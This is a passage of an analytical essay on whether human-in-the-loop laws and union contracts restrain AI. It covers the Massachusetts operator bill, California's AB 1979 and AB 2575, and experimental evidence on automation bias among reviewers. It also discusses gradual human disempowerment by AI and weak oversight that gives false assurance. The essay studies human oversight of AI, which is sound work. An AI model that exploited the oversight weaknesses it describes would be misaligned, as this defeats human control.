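Operator rules are usually much shorter, because they mainly specify where a person must be. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to the safety of autonomous vehicles* would bar an autonomous vehicle from carrying passengers or goods unless a human safety operator is physically present. According to BillTrack50, another legislation tracker, the operator must be able to monitor the vehicle's performance, take control of it and shut it down. The operator must also meet all state and federal qualifications for operating both automated and ordinary vehicles.

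The physical presence requirement would affect robotaxi companies most. A remote worker who helps many cars from an office would not satisfy it, so each car would need its own operator and the company would save little on labour.

The Teamsters (2025) campaigned for the bill and against a rival one that they said Waymo sponsored. Neither version of the operator bill passed. Lawmakers attached the House version to a study order in April 2026. FastDemocracy's *An Act relative to the safety of autonomous vehicles* shows that they attached the Senate version to another in July. In Massachusetts, a study order usually ends a bill's chances for the session.

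The US Federal Railroad Administration issued a rule on train crew size in April 2024, and it took effect that June. As issued, the rule requires at least two crew members on most trains, with exceptions for certain operations, including some on smaller railroads. Other railroads can apply to run trains with one person if they submit a risk assessment.

The agency proposed a minimum crew size in 2016, but withdrew the proposal in 2019 and tried to override state crew laws. A federal appeals court overturned that decision in 2021. Railroads then challenged the 2024 rule in court. Because the rule is an agency regulation, a later administration can try to repeal it without new legislation.

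The second crew member is usually the conductor, who can apply the emergency brake. The rule gives the conductor no special authority over automated systems, and it applies equally to trains with little automation. It guarantees that a second person is there to notice problems, which may be valuable, but it doesn't require anyone to check what software is doing.

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts won limits on automation through bargaining. The 2018 contract between the International Longshoremen's Association and port employers banned fully automated terminals and equipment. Employers could introduce semi-automated equipment only after agreeing with the union on staffing and worker protections. After a three-day strike in October 2024, the two sides negotiated a six-year contract, which union members ratified in February 2025. The new contract kept the ban on full automation and let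 employers introduce more technology in exchange for job guarantees.

The 2018 contract defined "fully automated" narrowly, as "devoid of human interaction". A crane that stacks containers by itself but needs a remote worker to lower each one onto a truck would seem to fall outside the ban. For most new equipment, the staffing terms therefore matter more than the ban, because they determine whether that worker handles one crane or six. Dockworkers can enforce their contract by closing the ports, and few other groups have comparable power. This makes the contract a plausible brake on port automation, but the ban doesn't give any individual worker the right to overrule a crane's software.

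### The two nurses' bills

On 30 September 2026, Newsom signed AB 1979, which limits what hospitals and clinics may use AI to do, and vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected workers who override AI. The California Nurses Association sponsored both bills. The veto was one of labour's few defeats that day. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, counted seven wins from the nine AI bills that unions had pushed for.

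AB 1979 became weaker with each draft. The California Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026) describes a March version that banned AI from any activity requiring a licensed professional's judgment. The April version, summarised in the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), let AI inform clinical decisions but not be their sole basis, and required a professional to exercise independent judgment when approving those decisions. By July, according to the Medical Board of California, the bill only required providers to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise that judgment.

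That weaker wording is in the signed law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026). A nurse who accepts forty triage recommendations in an hour without opening a chart still has the ability to exercise judgment. A hospital could probably satisfy this part of the law with an override button and a written policy that encourages nurses to use it.

Stricter provisions of AB 1979 bar hospitals from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. For example, a hospital could not replace a nurse with a chatbot for an assessment that only a nurse may lawfully make, or have an untrained aide do the assessment on a chatbot's instructions. These provisions probably slow automation more than any others in the law, although their reach depends on which functions other laws reserve for licensed staff.

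*California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) and *CWA Wins Raft of AI Protections in California* (Communications Workers of America) both describe AB 1979 as keeping licensed workers in charge of clinical decisions. That description fits the ban on independent AI but gives too much credit to the rule for software that only gives advice.

AB 1979's new rules on clinical AI do not protect a nurse who rejects a recommendation. AB 2575 would have added that protection. The final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker providing direct patient care "based solely on" the worker's decision to override clinical software or rely on it. The worker could have complained to the labor commissioner, who could have ordered temporary relief during the investigation.

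Suppose software rates a patient as low risk, but a nurse is worried by how the patient looks and keeps checking on them every 15 minutes. AB 2575 would have barred the hospital from punishing the nurse solely for disagreeing with the software. The hospital could still have disciplined the nurse for poor care or for breaking an ordinary procedure, but not for breaking a procedure that required nurses to accept the software's output. Because the ban covered only punishment "solely" for disagreement, employers could have cited another reason, such as neglected paperwork, and the commissioner would have had to decide whether to believe them.

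The bill would also have prevented a developer or hospital sued over harm from clinical software from escaping liability by arguing that a nurse's failure to override the software was the real cause. This responded directly to the problem Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Nurses would not have had full immunity, because defendants could still have presented evidence that someone else shared the fault.

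The California Assembly's *AB 2575* (2026) describes an earlier draft that would have required employers to tell workers about their authority to override the software. Lawmakers dropped this requirement before the final vote, so some workers might not have known they had any protection.

Hospitals opposed the bill. In the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a coalition argued that healthcare providers use AI to assist with care, not to make decisions. If so, hospitals should have little reason to punish anyone for disagreeing with the AI, and the ban on retaliation would have had little effect on them. The liability clause could have cost them more.

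National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* presents nurses as the last line of defence for patients. After Newsom vetoed AB 2575, the union said in a statement carried by Targeted News Service that he had given hospitals "a green light" to discipline nurses who override unsafe AI. This slightly overstates the veto's effect, because California already bars hospitals from retaliating against staff who complain about unsafe care. But a nurse who overrides a recommendation may not have complained to anyone, and AB 2575 would have clearly covered that nurse.

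### Stronger terms in union contracts

Some rules require a human to do the job. Merchant reports that Newsom also signed laws that prevent California State University from replacing its faculty with AI and require public school employees to be human. The Communications Workers of America says another new law requires large businesses to provide timely access to human customer service agents. Rules like these protect jobs directly but give workers no new power over the AI systems they use.

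Union contracts can be more specific than legislation. The UC Berkeley Labor Center's *Negotiating Tech* inventory collects hundreds of technology clauses from American agreements. Two well-known contracts have clauses that go further than California's new laws.

The Teamsters' national contract with the delivery company UPS has long restricted dismissals based on GPS tracking. Except in cases of dishonesty, UPS may not dismiss a driver solely on GPS data and must confirm the violation by direct observation or other evidence. Unlike under SB 947, a manager who suspects a driver of taking long unauthorised breaks needs evidence beyond the tracking record, such as a supervisor's report of seeing the van parked.

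The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with film and television companies barred the companies from requiring writers to use AI software such as ChatGPT, although a writer could choose to use it with the company's consent. AB 1979 doesn't give nurses an equivalent right to refuse. A hospital can require them to use clinical software as long as they can still exercise their own judgment.

These clauses cover only the workers under each contract, but a union can enforce them through a grievance without waiting for a state agency to investigate.

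Few of the rules limit how many machines one person must oversee, although that number largely determines whether the person has time to act. The Massachusetts bill sets the clearest limit, at one vehicle per operator.

| Rule | Person's place | Powers | Protection from retaliation | Machines per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1011, April draft (not passed) | Reviewing AI in electricity and gas operations | Reject, change or defer outputs | Yes, and no pressure that makes rejection impractical | No number, but enough staff for real review |
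| SB 1011, last draft (not passed) | Wherever the commission requires review | Left to the commission | None | No number; commission decides adequate staffing |
| SB 833 (not passed) | Monitoring AI in state-run infrastructure | Approve actions first, or review them periodically if approval is too disruptive | None | No limit |
| Massachusetts operator bill (not passed) | Inside the vehicle | Take control or shut it down | None in the official summary | One vehicle |
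| US train crew rule, as issued in 2024 | In a crew of at least two on most trains | No special power over automation | General railroad safety law | One train for two people |
| East Coast dockworkers' contract | Working with port equipment, on site or remotely | No individual override in the automation ban | Ordinary grievance process | Depends on staffing terms |
| AB 1979 (signed) | Treating patients with advice from AI | Keep the ability to use professional judgment | None in the new AI rules | No limit |
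| AB 2575 (vetoed) | Providing direct patient care | Override or rely on AI advice | Yes, if that was the only reason for the punishment | No limit |

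## Theoretical arguments that workplace rules restrain AI, and the replies

A robotaxi company with 1,000 cars on the road needs 1,000 operators on duty if the law requires one in every car. If the law lets one operator watch 20 cars from an office, the company needs only 50.

The simplest argument that human-in-the-loop rules restrain autonomous AI is that they require human work, which is slow and expensive. More ambitious arguments are that workplace rules could slow the training of frontier models by cutting AI companies' revenue, or that they could preserve human influence over institutions that would otherwise stop needing people.

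### Cost and speed

The argument about speed has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A rule keeps part of a process in human hands.
2. People do not get faster at that part when the machines around them improve.
3. Therefore the human part limits how fast the whole process can become.

Amdahl's law, a formula from parallel computing, gives the size of the limit. If a share *h* of the original time must stay human and the rest runs *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

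1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*)

Suppose an insurance claim takes 100 minutes to process, and a person must still do 10 minutes of the work. Software that is 50 times faster finishes the other 90 minutes in 1.8 minutes, so the claim takes 11.8 minutes, about 8.5 times faster than before. Full automation would take two minutes. With the human step in place, even infinitely fast software could not make processing more than 10 times faster.

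| Share of the original time that stays human | Gain if software is 50 times faster | Gain if software is 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 34 | 91 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If humans keep 10% of the work, the process is about six times slower than full automation in the middle column and about 100 times slower in the right-hand column. The same rule therefore becomes a stronger brake as AI improves, which gives companies more reason to escape it.

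*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the formula to chip design, where doing a fifth of the work 20 times faster makes the whole job only 1.235 times faster. But the paper points out that the steps in real projects overlap. A check that runs alongside other work may delay nothing, while a fixed slot for review can cause a longer delay than the formula predicts. If a safety committee meets only on Fridays, a proposal that is ready on Monday waits four days, even if AI wrote it in a minute.

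Employers also keep people in many processes even where no law requires it. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models the human effort of working with AI agents as the time people spend specifying a task, dividing it up, checking the output and correcting errors. Checking matters because small errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. Better agents need less help per step, but in Liang's model a task twice as long still takes twice the human effort, unless the agent needs no human help. These results follow from the model's assumptions, so they illustrate the effect but don't measure it.

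A legal rule restrains AI only to the extent that it requires more human checking than the employer would do anyway. Its effect is largest where the employer trusts the software enough to stop checking, or where automated tests can do the checking.

Across a whole economy, that gap could be large. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat tasks as "weak links", so a shortage of any one task limits total output. They estimate that about 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain) would have disappeared by 2023 if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving the machines for tasks already automated. The estimate is rough, partly because the economists used ChatGPT to identify which tasks businesses had automated each year. It suggests that a freeze on automation would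 be a powerful brake, but human-in-the-loop rules protect far fewer tasks than a freeze would.

### How many reviewers a rule requires

An employer can often avoid the delay by hiring more reviewers, which raises the cost of each decision. If software makes 1,000 decisions a day and each takes six minutes to review, the reviews take 100 hours, or the work of 12.5 people on eight-hour shifts. At one minute per decision, they take about 17 hours, slightly more than two people can do. At twenty seconds, the time that some military officers spent on the outputs of AI targeting systems, one person can finish in about five and a half hours.

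An employer might instead send people only the difficult cases. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) warns that these cases may take more work than average. If software settles 900 of the 1,000 cases and the other 100 take half an hour each, the employer still needs 6.25 reviewers, which is half the original labour for 10% of the cases.

Operator rules work the same way. Moving from one operator per car to one for every 20 cuts the number of operators by 95%, which removes most of the restraint. It also leaves the operator an average of three minutes an hour for each car, which weakens oversight.

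The best objection to the cost argument is that most rules let the employer decide how much work the human does. SB 947 sets no minimum time for checking a dismissal, and AB 1979 does not limit how many AI recommendations a nurse must handle in an hour. An employer that finds careful review expensive can shorten it. The cost argument is therefore convincing for the Massachusetts bill, which would have fixed the number of operators, but much less so for a duty to "review" or "corroborate".

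Workplace rules may also slow beneficial uses of AI more than harmful ones. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, because damage to a single link can do great harm. A criminal who uses AI to hack the financial system won't wait for a person's approval as a law-abiding hospital would. Liang makes the related point that carrying out known cyberattacks is mostly routine work, so the need for human judgment does little to slow it.

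This objection is weaker when the rule protects the link itself. If a person must approve every major switching operation on a power grid, an attacker who takes over the grid's AI still has to get past that person. A rule requiring human approval of warehouse dismissals does not provide this protection.

### Revenue and the business case for training

Human-in-the-loop rules might slow frontier development without mentioning it:

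1. AI companies need investors' money to train frontier models, and investors expect a profit.
2. The profit has to come from customers who deploy the models.
3. Rules that slow deployment reduce the profit that investors can expect.
4. Therefore the rules reduce the money available for training.

Anthropic's finances make it plausible that the company depends on future customers. Its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public showed revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The filing also showed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*). Companies are Anthropic's biggest customers, and *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) describes lower corporate spending as a threat to its revenue.

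But workplace rules would have to affect a lot of spending to restrain AI. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) reports that Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026. Business customers and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, drove most of the growth. Neither SB 947 nor AB 1979 requires a person to approve the code that Claude writes for a software company.

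If workplace rules nevertheless cost Anthropic 1% of that revenue, it would lose $470 million a year. Its run-rate revenue was growing by roughly $250 million a day, so it would have replaced that loss in about two days, and a 10% loss in less than three weeks. Such growth may not last, and the same loss would hurt much more in a slump.

Workplace rules could restrain AI more by lowering investors' expectations than by reducing sales. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its last funding round before the filing, presumably because they expect AI to take over much more work than it does now. If strict rules spread through medicine, law and accounting, investors might lower their forecasts and fund less training before the company lost any customers. This argument holds only if the rules are broad, strict and likely to last, and the rules that unions have won so far are mostly narrow.

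### A labour-led ban on research

Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) also treat investors' need for profit as important, but they doubt that limits on deployment would make people safer. In *Automation and its Discontents*, published in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, they argue that labour movements could win a much stronger measure, a lasting international ban on frontier AI research.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne propose using AI accidents as warning shots to build support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that letting accidents happen is hard to justify. They add that companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, and that a truly dangerous system might behave well until it was too late to stop it.

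They argue that mass unemployment would be harder to dismiss. Unemployed workers could ally with small businesses that AI also threatened, and unions could coordinate across borders better than a small group of AI safety organisations. Together they could press governments to freeze AI before it took more jobs. A freeze would also prevent more powerful systems that might threaten humanity, even if most campaigners cared only about work.

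The plan depends on automation arriving as a shock. If jobs disappear slowly, governments can calm people with small concessions, and workers may blame themselves for not learning new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that supporters of a ban might, in the short run, oppose policies that soften the effects of automation, such as labour protections, taxes on AI deployment and a universal basic income. A human-in-the-loop rule that saves jobs for a few years would be one of these policies, so a union that wins one could weaken the movement that might later stop frontier research.

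The East Coast dockworkers are some evidence against this, because their ban on full automation did not stop them from striking in 2024. However, few unions are as strong.

The ethical objection is that the plan would let workers suffer so that their anger could serve a goal they may not share. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that such strategies are "ethically dubious", but consider this one less objectionable than exploiting accidents. Society usually lets employers who follow basic procedures, such as giving notice, replace workers with machines because almost everyone benefits in the long run. That defence doesn't fit the plan very well, because workers would bear the losses from automation and the ban would then prevent many of the later gains that were supposed to justify them.

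The plan could also backfire. Sterri and Skjelbred worry that unemployed experts might misuse AI, that economic distress might help authoritarian leaders, and that rising international tension might make nuclear war more likely. Workers might also distrust allies who had done nothing to protect their jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred imagine some people in the AI safety community speeding up automation while others build coalitions with labour, but recognise that the strategy could fail if the public found out.

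### Would research continue if deployment slowed?

Sterri and Skjelbred reject the gentler strategy of restricting deployment. They expect a deployment ban to have weak popular support and to let research continue. Investors could keep funding that research while they looked for ways around the ban or tried to turn the public against it. When the ban ended, companies would release much more capable models all at once, without the gradual use that helps reveal problems. Unemployment would also rise more suddenly.

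They also consider the objection that AI will become dangerous before it has replaced enough workers to cause a backlash. They reply that developers need to sell products along the way, because investors will stop paying if they see no prospect of profit. This seems to conflict with their prediction that investors would fund research throughout a deployment ban. Both claims can hold if investors expect the ban to be short, in which case it would mostly delay the release of new models. A ban that looked permanent might deprive research of money.

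Human-in-the-loop rules are much weaker than either kind of ban. Companies can still sell models for most purposes, so the rules are unlikely to cut off research funding. For the same reason, they are unlikely to cause the sudden release that Sterri and Skjelbred fear.

Internal deployment would continue too, because a rule for hospitals does not apply to the thousands of agents working on Anthropic's own research. Slower deployment outside the company would affect that research only through the company's budget, unless workers at AI companies won their own rules.

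### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose influence even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to educate its citizens and keep them productive. It also has to avoid angering its police and soldiers too much, because they can refuse orders. Governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Tax revenue from AI companies could put many more governments in that position.

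The case for human-in-the-loop rules adds a step to this account:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need human work.
2. AI is removing that need.
3. A law that requires human work keeps some of the need in place.
4. Therefore the law preserves some human influence.

The doubtful step is the added claim that a legal requirement can stand in for a real need. A benefits office might have software decide every claim and require 30 clerks to sign the decisions. Even if the clerks never changed a decision, they would still earn wages, which would give them some power as consumers and taxpayers. They could also strike, and no decision would take effect until they returned. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage when AI can do their members' work, and a mandatory human signature would give some of it back, even if the signer's role were nominal.

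That power is fragile, however. Clerks who never use their judgment are easy to replace with other people, and after a few years they may no longer know how to decide a claim. The office also needs them only because the law requires a human signature. A government can repeal that requirement whenever it has the votes, whereas changing a law wouldn't end its dependence on human soldiers.

Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden. If people rely on the state to protect their place in the economy, they depend more on the state continuing to serve them. Unions would need political power to defend the signature requirement, and AI might be weakening that power at the same time.

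People at the top of government could also keep their formal authority but understand too little to use it. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who still pass laws but ask AI systems what to pass, how to write it and what the existing law means. Oversight boards might survive but be unable to follow what the systems do.

This suggests that rules reserving a task for workers preserve more of their influence than rules requiring workers to sign off on what AI has done. If only a nurse may assess a patient, nurses keep practising the skill and the hospital needs their knowledge. If AI assesses the patient and a nurse confirms the result, the hospital needs the nurse's licence but perhaps not much else.

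### Competition between firms and countries

Competition could weaken even a well-designed rule. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to lose business to rivals that give AI more control. A law can prevent this among companies in the same market by binding all of them, but it can't bind competitors abroad. If only some countries restrain AI, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence.

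How much this matters depends on whether the work can be done elsewhere. A patient in Boston needs a nurse in Boston, and a robotaxi there has to obey Massachusetts law, but an insurer can have its claims processed almost anywhere. When human involvement makes a process 100 times slower than full automation, as in the earlier calculation, governments will find it hard to keep the rule in an industry that competes internationally.

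Kulveit and colleagues list mandatory human oversight of critical decisions among their possible remedies, but they expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. The incentive to get around a rule grows with the value of the automation it prevents. They think such measures could still allow time for more durable solutions.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that scenarios in which people gradually lose influence to AI pay little attention to strikes, union bargaining and political conflict. These could reverse the trend, but the scenarios focus on feedback that speeds it up. They also assume that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere, although the EU, with its stronger tradition of workers' rights and social security, might handle the disruption better than the United States. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals,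 who may be better able to organise than those who lost their jobs in earlier waves of automation.

The reply makes a persuasive case that resistance is possible, but not that it will succeed. Jedlička concedes that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, and that the direct impact of the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes and revolutions, but expect AI to make both less effective. A strike hurts an employer that needs its workers, so unions probably have their best chance of winning strong rules before AI can do most of their members' jobs.

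### The false-assurance objection

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that a weak rule can be worse than none, contrary to what all these arguments assume. Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight, 23 of which were laws or bills. Based on experiments and field studies of people who use algorithms, Green concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies require. If so, requiring human oversight does little to prevent harm but makes officials and the public more comfortable with flawed software.

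One of Green's examples is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The court worried that the program might be inaccurate or unfair, but let judges consider its scores in sentencing if they used their own discretion and received a list of warnings about it. Green replies that a program too unreliable to use without a judge should not influence a sentence unless there is evidence that judges can correct its errors.

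Human oversight can also protect the people who chose the software from blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the software's suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators may well have been careless, but they had not chosen the system.

This objection challenges the claim that human-in-the-loop rules slow AI deployment, as well as the claim that they provide oversight. A hospital board might hesitate to buy triage software, then approve it once the lawyers confirm that a nurse will have the final say, in which case the rule has sped up deployment.

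It is less clear that weak rules take the place of stronger ones. Newsom signed AB 1979, which set a weak rule on clinical advice, the same day he vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected staff who override such advice. The timing fits the objection, but he might have vetoed AB 2575 even without AB 1979. In Europe, by contrast, the GDPR's weak rule on "solely" automated decisions did not prevent the EU from adopting the much stricter Platform Work Directive six years after the GDPR took effect.

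The same substitution could happen with frontier AI. Lawmakers might pass a rule about dismissals, tell voters that they have put humans in control of AI, and leave the companies that build the models alone. This would be hard to prove, because lawmakers rarely explain why they didn't write a bill.

Green wants governments to stop treating human oversight as a sufficient safeguard, but not to abandon it. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify its use in writing, show evidence that any planned human oversight works, and win public approval. A public hospital held to this standard for triage software would need to show beforehand that nurses who saw the software's scores could catch its mistakes. This would probably slow deployment more than a signature requirement does, because the hospital could not use the software on any patient without that evidence.

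## Controlled experiments on people who check machines

If a hospital had to show in advance that its nurses could catch software's mistakes, it could consult decades of research, much of it discouraging. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the older experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually studied separately, and traced both problems to how people divide their attention.

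Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little. It occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the monitoring for their attention. A control-room operator who is busy on the phone may miss a screen that shows a power line overheating. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, such as ignoring the overheating line because no alarm sounded, and errors of commission, such as switching off the wrong line on the software's advice despite a map that shows the mistake. Both experts and novices make these errors, and training and explicit instructions to check the system do not reliably prevent them.

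### People alone, AI alone, and both together

A rule that gives a person the final decision is based on the assumption that the person will improve on the software. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this assumption by pooling 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together.

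They expressed the results as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Performance of people and AI together | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
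| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 (could be zero) |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People clearly did better with AI than without it, but the two together usually did worse than the better of them alone. The losses came in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options. Human-in-the-loop rules mostly concern decisions of this kind, such as whether to dismiss a worker or admit a patient. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as most review rules require.

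Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered most. In one set of experiments with the same design, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. When the task was identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the software. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence level made no significant difference.

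This is awkward for rules meant to last. A nurse who is better at triage than today's software may improve its decisions, but could make a later version's decisions less accurate by overruling it.

The newer evidence looks similar. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 effects, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, but the match with the earlier result makes a large error less likely.

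Both analyses measure average performance, so they can't show how often a reviewer prevents a disaster. A reviewer who makes routine decisions slightly worse could still be worth having if they stopped one disastrous gas-valve command.

### A thousand decisions, 20 of them wrong

Suppose software recommends 1,000 dismissals and 20 of them are wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturns 5% of the sound ones. The reviewer stops 12 wrongful dismissals and misses 8, but also overturns 49 of the 980 sound ones. The review therefore raises the number of errors from 20 to 57, and only 12 of the reviewer's 61 objections are right.

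In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

where *e* is the software's error rate, *c* is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and *f* is the share of sound decisions the reviewer overturns. For this reviewer, the break-even point is an error rate of about 7.7%.

| Errors before review | Caught | Missed | Sound decisions reversed | Errors after review |
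|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 49 | 57 |
| 77 | 46 | 31 | 46 | 77 |
| 200 | 120 | 80 | 40 | 120 |

Whether the review is worthwhile also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With 20 errors, the reviewer reverses about four sound dismissals for each wrongful one they stop. If firing someone wrongly is more than four times as bad as keeping someone the employer had good reason to fire, the review still does more good than harm. Many people would accept that trade for dismissals, but on a power grid, blocking a sound command could be as dangerous as carrying out a wrong one.

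An employer could also pause the 61 dismissals the reviewer objects to and send them to a second person. If the second reviewer is equally skilled and judges independently, and a reversal needs both of them, they stop about 7 of the 20 wrongful dismissals and reverse only 2 or 3 sound ones. That leaves about 15 errors, fewer than with no review, but more people wrongly lose their jobs than with a single reviewer. In practice the same cases would probably confuse both reviewers, so the improvement in total errors would be smaller.

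### Biased advice in hiring and lending

Reviewers can also pick up a bias from the software they are supposed to check. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington and Indiana University asked 528 online participants to screen applicants for jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unsuitable.

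Participants did the first round alone. In the other three, they saw recommendations from a simulated AI with no, moderate or severe racial bias. When they worked without AI or with the unbiased version, they favoured white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When a severely biased AI recommended candidates for high-status jobs, participants favoured the same group as the AI about 90% of the time. With moderate bias, their choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's recommendations. Even participants who thought the AI's advice was poor often shifted towards it.

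The design made it easy to follow the AI. Anyone who picked three of the four qualified candidates had to take two from one group, and the AI's advice was an obvious tiebreaker. Each participant also saw only one severely biased list, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. Experienced recruiters might have done better over hundreds of applications, especially if they saw the totals by race. The experiment is better evidence that reviewing cases one by one is a poor way to find discrimination than that recruiters follow AI 90% of the time.

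*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Members of the public first added up numbers and played a game that involved repaying a loan. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy chose whom to hire or lend to from pairs of these people. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

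Some of the professionals decided alone. Others had help from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned the people using the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Professionals given the generic AI were just as likely to follow it as the other group was to follow the fair AI. Professionals who decided alone had somewhat favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI turned it into discrimination against women. In its summary, the European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

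But these professionals did not defer to the AI much. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, roughly the opposite of automation bias. A biased system can evidently change outcomes even when reviewers reject many of its recommendations.

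The professionals had stated their own preferences before seeing any advice, which may be one reason they followed it less closely than the participants in the Washington experiment did. In later interviews, some said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. A manager who corroborates a dismissal under SB 947 also works for the employer and may feel the same pressure.

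### Doctors who check AI advice

Medicine has some of the most detailed experiments on how people respond to wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did much better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

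Language models support their answers with an argument and often sources, which could make errors easier to find or more convincing. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found evidence of both effects. They had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each. After answering each question alone, the physicians saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches and cites medical texts, and could change their own.

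The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When CORA was wrong and a physician had been right, physicians who saw no support for CORA in the citations kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a citation supported CORA kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign the citations, but the gap is very wide.

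The experiment also fits the pattern in the pooled results. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA by itself was right about seven times in eight. Physicians who could overrule it therefore seem to have done better than they would have alone, but slightly worse than CORA. The comparison is rough because it doesn't cover exactly the same answers.

Doctors trained to use AI were still misled by its mistakes. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice for one group, which scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other. The newsletter AI-Rx puts the gap at 14 percentage points. Both groups had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would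 have done worse.

A randomised trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) had a much more encouraging result. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings by pathologists. By the researchers' strict definition, pathologists did harm by adopting its error in only 12 of these. Being able to judge the tissue images themselves may have helped, but it is hard to say how much of the difference from the mammogram experiment came from the pathologists' skill and how much from the AI or the cases.

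### People who check AI agents

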